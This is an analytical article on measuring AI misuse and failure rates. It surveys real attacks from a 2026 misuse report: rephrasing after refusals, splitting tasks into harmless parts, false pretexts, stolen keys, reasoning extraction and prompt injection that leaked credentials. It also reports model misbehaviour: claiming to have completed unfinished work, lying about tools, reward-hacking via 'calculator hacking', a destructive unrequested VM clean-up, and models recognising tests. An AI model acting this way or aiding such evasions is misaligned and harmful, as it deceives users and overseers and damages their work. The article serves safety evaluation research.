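A 2021 contest shows why the number of queries can be a poor measure of the labour an attack takes. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If the winning team spent the extra time working on its attack, that attack may have taken more labour despite using fewer queries.

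Researchers can also misjudge an attack by testing a model by itself. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as layered, with the first layers blocking large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so an attacker may not know which attempt triggered it. This design makes the score that a search relies on slow to arrive and hard to interpret.

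Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recommend that threat models cover the whole system and include the attacker's costs. They also see value in a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That defence would fail a test against the strongest possible attacker.

### How attackers got help from Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives the most detailed picture of how attackers use a chatbot in practice. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes 36 cases, not counting campaigns by other AI developers to copy Claude's abilities. Ten are in the chapter on surveillance, nine are influence operations, six involve conventional weapons, five involve biological research, five are cyber operations, and one is a dating scam.

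For 16 of these cases, the description makes it reasonably clear how the actor got help. Some actors used more than one method, so the counts in the table add up to more than 16.

| How the actor got help | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Made requests that the model or its filters let through | 6 | Iranian units building surveillance software |
| Hid the purpose or gave a false identity | 4 | A Chinese weapons developer posing as a US defence manufacturer |
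| Rephrased after a refusal or objection | 3 | A firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia |
| Used stolen keys | 3 | A hacktivist attacking European political parties |
| Split the work into harmless-looking parts | 2 | An Iranian developer of phishing pages and malware |
| Used a weaker or more permissive model | 2 | A researcher working on avian influenza |

The other 20 descriptions contain little about this beyond mentions of VPNs or multiple accounts, so the table doesn't show how common each method is. None of the 36 mentions a noise string or any other jailbreak found by automated search.

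#### Requests that met no refusal

The Iranian units worked for domestic security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools. One was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected people's identities from social networks.

The dating scam depended on one set of instructions that read like those of a normal role-play service. A Chinese company used them to have Claude play characters on more than 20 dating apps that the company advertised as fully human. No single conversation showed how the company made money from the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, even in a few where its reasoning had identified the harm. It wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

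A search for ways around a refusal would have missed these failures. One operator can also greatly affect the failure rate. In the scam, one successful set of instructions produced millions of bad outputs, so a small sample of users could easily have missed most of the harm.

Such a case isn't always clearly a failure. In two of the biological cases, researchers redesigned toxins or built a program to optimise venom molecules, and the safety classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from getting information about known biological weapons. The researchers were professionals studying new compounds that could become medicines as well as weapons. Wording a prompt differently wouldn't settle whether the model should have helped them.

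#### False pretexts and second attempts

A weapons developer posing as a US manufacturer used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. The developer's real customer was probably the Chinese navy. The spies in Anthropic's November 2025 report had used a similar pretext, claiming to be security testers. Automated search programs such as PAIR also find this kind of lie.

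Some actors used role-play differently from forum jailbreaks such as DAN. Two Chinese surveillance operations told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, which seems to have accurately described the job. The role included the rules of the operators' employer.

Other actors changed their requests after Claude objected. One account linked to Chinese security agencies asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. The Malaysian operation used milder terms in place of the wording Claude had objected to and continued building the same tool. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral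 names and kept the scoring.

These people were doing by hand roughly what PAIR does automatically. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts they needed, so we can't compare that number with the number a program is allowed. They also didn't always get what they wanted. When the Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims from anonymous sources.

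#### Work divided into harmless pieces

The Iranian malware developer presented the project as a series of ordinary web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions. The results included fake login pages and a program that recorded what victims typed.

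A weapons group in Yemen also divided its work between sessions and concealed its purpose while using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

None of the search programs described earlier splits a job across separate sessions. Even if one did, its judge could miss the harm. Suppose a project needs a login form, a script that forwards the form's contents, and a page that looks like a bank's. A judge that scores each piece separately may correctly mark all three as harmless, and the search will then discard an approach that works. To find this kind of failure, a program would have to score the finished project, which takes longer and requires a different definition of success.

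#### Stolen keys and weaker models

An API key lets a program use a paid service, which bills the key's owner. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys gave attackers free computing power and made their requests appear to come from legitimate customers. They don't make a model more likely to comply, so a search for better prompts can't reveal this weakness. A provider has to look for it in billing and account records.

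Some actors avoided strong safeguards instead of trying to defeat them. The avian influenza researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. In another case, a platform for biologists used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Its developers built an automatic test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude.

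The Chinese AI developer Zhipu acted similarly when it tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of leading models. Its employees gave up on Claude Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Attackers therefore compare models themselves, and a red-teaming score that ranks models correctly may help predict which ones they will choose.

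### Attackers who run searches

Some real attackers run automated searches, mostly against targets other than a model's refusals. The clearest example is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic's evidence links to the known group Midnight Blizzard. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the security products no longer flagged it, then prepared the new version for live attacks.

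This is the same loop as in an evolutionary jailbreak search, with a security product's detection result as the score. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted more of the burden onto defenders, because an attacker may now be able to get around a new detection rule faster than defenders can write and distribute it.

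A group of Chinese-speaking operators used AI agents to find flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents took the software apart, suggested possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code on copies in the group's own laboratory, and revised it whenever it didn't work. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

Neither description mentions gradients, but a search can work without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same procedure as GCG but makes random changes and keeps the best one. So real attackers may still optimise even if they don't compute gradients.

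One case in Anthropic's report comes much closer to an automated jailbreak search. Several Chinese AI developers were trying to distil Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. They especially wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic has safeguards to protect. One of the developers sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but some worked, and the developer used those techniques in a larger campaign.

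Here the developer targeted the safeguards around the model itself, and selected inputs by testing them automatically or at least in bulk. Anthropic doesn't say whether the developer used the results of early requests to write later ones. If not, this was bulk testing rather than a search that improves its inputs over time. The attackers were well-funded AI laboratories seeking training data, so their methods may not be typical of someone who wants help with a crime.

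The economic argument of Apruzzese and colleagues helps explain why a laboratory would do this. A search is worth running if the attacker can reuse the result many times. Alibaba's distillation campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and added the same prompt to each request. Running 12,000 trial requests would add little to a campaign of that size. A fraudster who needs one convincing email has little reason to run thousands of tests, especially if a polite request might work.

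How hard an attack is also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Malware developers can often test their work on their own copy of a security product without the defender noticing. Someone testing prompts on a commercial chatbot sends every failed attempt to the defender, who may close the account. A closed account matters less to attackers who use stolen keys or fake accounts, because they can replace them. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and shifted its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts.

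Other developers found weaknesses in the service around the model. Claude's interface returned a coded reference instead of the full reasoning, so that a later request could continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. A search that optimises the wording of a single message wouldn't discover this method, because it depended on moving data between sessions.

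### Prompt injection in the field

Anthropic's report describes two kinds of prompt injection by real attackers. In one, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking companies targeted a company that sells AI services. The attacker planted instructions in the company's automated system for running evaluations in an isolated environment. The instructions caused the system to disclose its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The attacker then used the stolen keys to continue attacking the company and to attack others.

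In a later campaign from the same infrastructure, the attacker attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. They had found one method that worked and repeated it against each company with slight changes. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude, and every attempt to get it failed.

In the other kind of attack, several groups used prompt injection to steal the production keys of services built on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to different AI models.

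Both kinds of attack gave the attacker something valuable that worked outside the conversation. In many laboratory tests, by contrast, an injection succeeds if the assistant takes a chosen action. Attackers can use a stolen key to fund further attacks, and the company that owns it may not notice for weeks. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen AI key for about three weeks.

Anthropic doesn't publish the injected text, so we can't tell whether any of it looked like an optimised string. The repeated attack on 30 companies suggests a template that needed only small adjustments. A person wrote such a template in the prompt-injection contest described earlier. But programs such as GPT-Red can also write fluent injections, so an ordinary-looking instruction wouldn't prove that a person wrote it.

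These incidents also can't show how common planted instructions are. Checking a large sample of the web pages, emails and documents that AI assistants read would give a better estimate. Even then, researchers would have to distinguish real attacks from jokes and security demonstrations, and find out whether any assistant had followed the instructions.

### What the records leave out

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they are more likely to include unusual methods and less likely to include routine fraud. The absence of noise strings from these cases is some evidence that such strings are rare in serious misuse of Claude, because they would have been novel enough to report and are easy for a filter to spot. But Anthropic says it has published only a small sample of the techniques used for distillation, and it may have good reason to withhold a jailbreak that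 still works.

The absence of prompts from PAIR or similar programs is much weaker evidence, because such prompts can look as if a person wrote them. If a fraudster had another model write a convincing cover story, an investigator reading the conversation might see only the story. A large number of similar attempts might reveal that a program was used, unless the attacker had developed the prompt on a different model.

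Investigators are also limited to the traffic they can see. The platform for biologists used a service that didn't retain conversations, so Anthropic couldn't read them. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national surveillance system that then ran on local models, so banning the account didn't stop it. Anyone who downloads an open model can use it without leaving records at an AI company. A company's misuse reports are therefore least informative about these users, who could most easily use GCG because they have the weights that a gradient search needs.

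The results also depend on how investigators find cases. Anthropic discovered many of the operations through its own monitoring, but it found the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. After an investigation, the company often builds detectors based on the behaviour it has just seen. These help it catch similar operations, so familiar methods may look more common than they are.

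In a more systematic search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of biological research activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses. The review covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions. It gives no failure rate because Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the model should have refused.

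Anthropic's claims about distillation need particular care because the companies it accuses are its competitors. It has a commercial interest in presenting their models as copies and its own safeguards as effective. Only Anthropic can examine the account records and prompts, so outsiders can check only parts of what it reports, such as articles and apps that appeared in public.

Public incident databases, by contrast, usually include only harms that somebody has noticed, and the victim of a scam rarely knows which model wrote the messages or what the scammer typed to get them. Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples in their search, perhaps partly because incident reports seldom include enough technical detail to identify one. They also searched in 2022, before jailbreaking chatbots became common.

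An AI company has the prompts but often can't see the damage. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, so it looks for the results in public posts and news coverage. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. In other cases, far fewer failures helped attackers steal the records of hundreds of thousands of people.

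## Predicting failure rates in real traffic

Incident reports show that some failures helped attackers, but they don't show how often a model fails. Automated searches don't show this either, because a search looks for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, whether or not anybody sends them. Estimating a rate takes a large sample of real inputs, because many failures happen only a few times in 100,000 responses.

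Failure rates can be much higher on selected prompts than on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives both rates for harassment. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy 17.8% of the time on difficult prompts from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. In a sample of typical ChatGPT conversations, an estimated 0.056% of responses broke the policy, a rate about 320 times lower.

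No fixed ratio converts a model's failure rate on difficult prompts into its failure rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for GPT-5.4. On difficult prompts, the model failed 16.9% of the time for graphic violence and 6.7% for sexual content. In real use, it failed 13.7 times per 100,000 responses for graphic violence and 110.2 times for sexual content. Graphic violence was the more common of the two failures on difficult prompts, but sexual content was about eight times as common in real use.

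### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast failures among 100,000 queries of the same kind. They started from each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the bad behaviour.

A query with *p* = 0.1% nearly always gets a safe answer, so a test that takes one answer per query would probably record no failure. Measuring *p* shows how likely the model was to fail.

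Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest *p*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. *Q*(1,000) is then roughly what to expect from the worst query in a set of 1,000. To forecast *Q* for larger sets, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. A result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries:

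log(1/*n*) = *a* · ψ(*n*) + *b*

Here ψ(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* reaches, and *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = e^(*b*/*a*)

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the worst has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth worst has 0.01%. These mark the top 0.1% and the top 1% of queries. The value of −log *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91 between them, which means it shrinks by a quarter when *n* grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. (The real method fits a line through all ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.)

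| Number of queries | −log *Q* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

With one answer per query, the original test would have had at most a 10% chance of showing any failures. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the model would still fail on the worst query only about once in 50 tries. But the worst 1,000 queries together would have a roughly 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer, and the other 99,000 would add to that. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and found it can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad answer.

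### How accurate the extrapolation is

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude without the usual refusal training to write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries as tests and larger samples as simulated deployments. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass without writing any answers.

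The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

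A fixed sentence doesn't represent harmful help well, because a model can word such help in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The method also applies to failures with no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model to choose between two actions. In some questions, one action would give the model more power or prevent people from shutting it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently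 on an open-ended task.

Forecasts can also make automated red teaming more efficient. Jones and colleagues considered a tester choosing between a cheap model for generating attacks and one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. After a small trial of both, the tester forecasts which model would find the worse query on the same budget. The forecast picked the right model in 63% of 223 set-ups, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

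These forecasts all assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments this was true by design, because one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the method handles an increase in scale, but not a change in what people ask. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

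Another difficulty is the cost of measuring small probabilities. If a query fails once in 10,000 answers, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that fails more often, then weight each answer to correct for the change:

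estimated *p* = average of [1 if harmful, 0 if not] × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe one)

With this method, about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Estimating *p* for a given query therefore takes less sampling, but a developer still needs to know which queries people send.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its queries from real use. It has five steps.

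1. Take recent conversations with the current model and pick user messages at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
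5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the responses.

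The baseline was what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that had previously made models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the disallowed-content categories and gave 27 comparisons between one release and the next. In 13 of them, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

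This difference is smaller than it looks from the percentages. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with little real change, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

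The other misses show how a test of difficult cases can mislead. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use. A developer relying on the difficult prompts would have thought the new model was worse.

This result is only indirect evidence about failures found by search, because no optimiser wrote or revised the difficult prompts. Like prompts found by search, however, they were kept because they caused failures. If selection alone makes prompts a poor guide to changes in real use, adding optimisation may make them a worse one, but Williams and colleagues did not test that.

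### Predicting the size of the rate

Predicting an exact rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues measure the error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so predicting 10 when the truth is 15 gives an error of 1.5, as does predicting 15 when the truth is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5.

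For the formal comparison on GPT-5.4, they used a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed result look improbable:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the predicted rate and *K* is the number of failures among *N* responses. A lower score is better. To get rates from the difficult prompts, they used the results for three earlier models to fit a relationship between test failures and real failures in each category. Deployment simulation did better in six of the nine categories, with *p* = 0.0469 for the average difference, which means that chance alone would produce an advantage this large a little under 5% of the time.

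That is weak evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and tests in advance, but after seeing the outcomes they corrected a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts, so they say the result is not confirmatory. The only forecasts they made before GPT-5.4's release gave *p* = 0.13. They then improved the simulation and made new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the real failure rates.

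Deployment simulation also failed to beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
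|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have completed work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
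| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change forecast missed. But the simulation underestimated the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. These two errors account for most of its poor average.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the simulated failure rates still differed from the real ones. If the simulation had matched the service, the largest forecasting error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Failure rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use, so a failure rate describes a model, its users and its software settings at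 a particular time.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar failures. These figures measure how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

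### Failures with no attacker

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

A search for harmful content would miss calculator hacking. The user's question is harmless, the model doesn't refuse it, and the answer may even be correct. A judge that scores responses for dangerous information would therefore give the response a zero, and the search would discard it. A program could search for calculator hacking if somebody first described the behaviour to it, but nobody knew to describe it before it appeared.

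Replaying ordinary conversations avoids part of this problem because the audit can check for anything the model did wrong. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They tested this after the fact and on one fairly common failure, so it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others. OpenAI has also looked for unlisted failures by having models find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then consider whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused the change.

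In the table, failures that need no attacker are much more common than those in which the model helps with wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed work about 16 times as often as it helped with violent wrongdoing. The comparison depends on the graders, and OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. A false claim about finished work also usually does less damage than a useful answer about a weapon.

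Some failures do serious damage even without an attacker, though, especially when a model can act on a computer. During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and the user may have lost unsaved work.

To forecast such failures, a simulation has to imitate the files and services the model works with, because running an unreleased model on real ones could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of the original task, the original conversation, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.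 Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the next flagship, received about half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI warns in the same card that success rates on jailbreaks written by attacker models such as GPT-Red are "not representative of performance on real production traffic".

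None of these figures gives the share of traffic that is misuse. The number of harmful responses depends on both how many people ask and how often the model complies:

harmful responses = harmful requests × share that the model answers

GPT-5.4's rate of 15.9 cases of help with violent wrongdoing per 100,000 responses could come from 16 requests that it almost always answered or from 1,590 that it refused 99% of the time. OpenAI would need to act differently in each case, and would have to count the refused requests too to tell which it faces. The toxicity counts from WildChat, the public chat logs described earlier, include requests that the model refused, but they cover a free, anonymous service from 2023 and 2024.

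### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. It could distort any measured failure rate. That includes a search's success rate, because a search sends the model long series of unusual requests that may look nothing like ordinary work.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by having GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For the conventional tests, which covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming, the figure was at least 98.9%.

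This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or that recognition changes its behaviour. Its written reasoning suggests it may do both. In the tests of cheating and scheming, the model reasoned about how people were grading or monitoring it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. A separate monitor also flagged such reasoning as influencing the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the simulation. None of the conventional tests was an automated jailbreak search, so these results don't show how much recognition affects the failures that such searches find.

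Transformer reported in September 2026 that Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found higher rates of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### Public chats in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error against real failure rates was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would fail more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

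*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though they were at least a year older than the behaviour. They were much less reliable for failures involving tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as in other categories. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so they provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it works by itself for an hour.

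Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. Among the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

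This result is the best sign so far that an automated test with artificial scenarios can rank models correctly even if it can't estimate how often they fail. Sheahan and Carroll give two possible explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement shows little about the rare, serious failures that Petri was built to find. The comparison used old public chats instead of current traffic, and an OpenAI model as the judge.

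### What a sample of traffic misses

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model fails once in ten million messages, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. At a billion messages a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times daily. That would matter if the model were giving people working instructions for a weapon, though it may not if the failure were a rude joke.

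Williams and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a developer could look for rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. This would help only if the developer knew which conversations were risky and had some of them on record. Those records may be missing for a new model, because it may have abilities that users of the old one never tried to exploit.

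The sample can also leave out the people most likely to cause harm. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. Their main study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. Someone planning a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat or turn off data sharing. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report used stolen API keys, and a sample like this one would exclude all such traffic.

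Adaptive attackers are also a problem because the simulation replays messages that people wrote to an older model. An attacker will rephrase a request that the new model refuses, but the simulation stops after one response. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that may hold only for ordinary users and not for the few who keep trying. A forecast also can't account for a jailbreak that someone discovers and posts after release, which could raise the failure rate within days.

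OpenAI therefore describes deployment simulation as a complement to red teaming. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that work for many different harmful requests. One such jailbreak might never appear in a million sampled conversations and still give a determined attacker all the harmful output they wanted.

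## What happens when found failures are patched

Developers who run searches like these usually want to fix the failures they find. They can train the model to refuse the input that caused a failure, or train a filter to block that input. Either fix will probably work on the same input. To find out whether it also works on other inputs, developers need a second test that uses attacks of a different kind from those in the training data.

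### Training against one kind of attack

Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, years before ChatGPT. Someone with a classifier's weights can compute tiny pixel changes that make it give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes such images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions to find out whether this and other defences also help with the differences that occur naturally between photographs.

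A classifier that is better in general will also do better on new photographs, whether or not it has a defence. To allow for this, Taori and colleagues measured

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the standard test

The expected accuracy comes from 78 classifiers with no special defence. As an invented example, suppose undefended classifiers that score 80% on the standard test typically score 70% on the new photographs. A defended classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 73% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

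Researchers collected one set of new photographs, ImageNetV2, in an attempt to reproduce the standard test. A classifier's resistance to computed changes had a correlation of −0.05 with its effective robustness on this set, so it did not help predict how the classifier would handle the new photographs. Resistance to artificial noise, blur and weather was only slightly more predictive, with a correlation of 0.24.

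Adversarial training was more useful when the natural changes were small, as they are between neighbouring frames of a video. It raised effective robustness by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But it also made classifiers less accurate overall. Adversarially trained classifiers with the common ResNet-50 design still did worse on the hardest frames than those without the training, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, adversarial training raised one classifier's accuracy by 5.7 points.

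Training on larger and more varied sets of images was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural change, and it didn't always work. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One classifier trained on 300 times the usual number of images showed no gain in effective robustness.

Another test set, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier had got wrong. Less accurate classifiers scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate ones, each extra point on the standard test came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The photographs seem to have been hard partly because of weaknesses specific to ResNet-50, so later classifiers could improve on them quickly without improving as much on other images. A collection of prompts that last year's chatbot failed on may similarly overstate how much this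 year's has improved.

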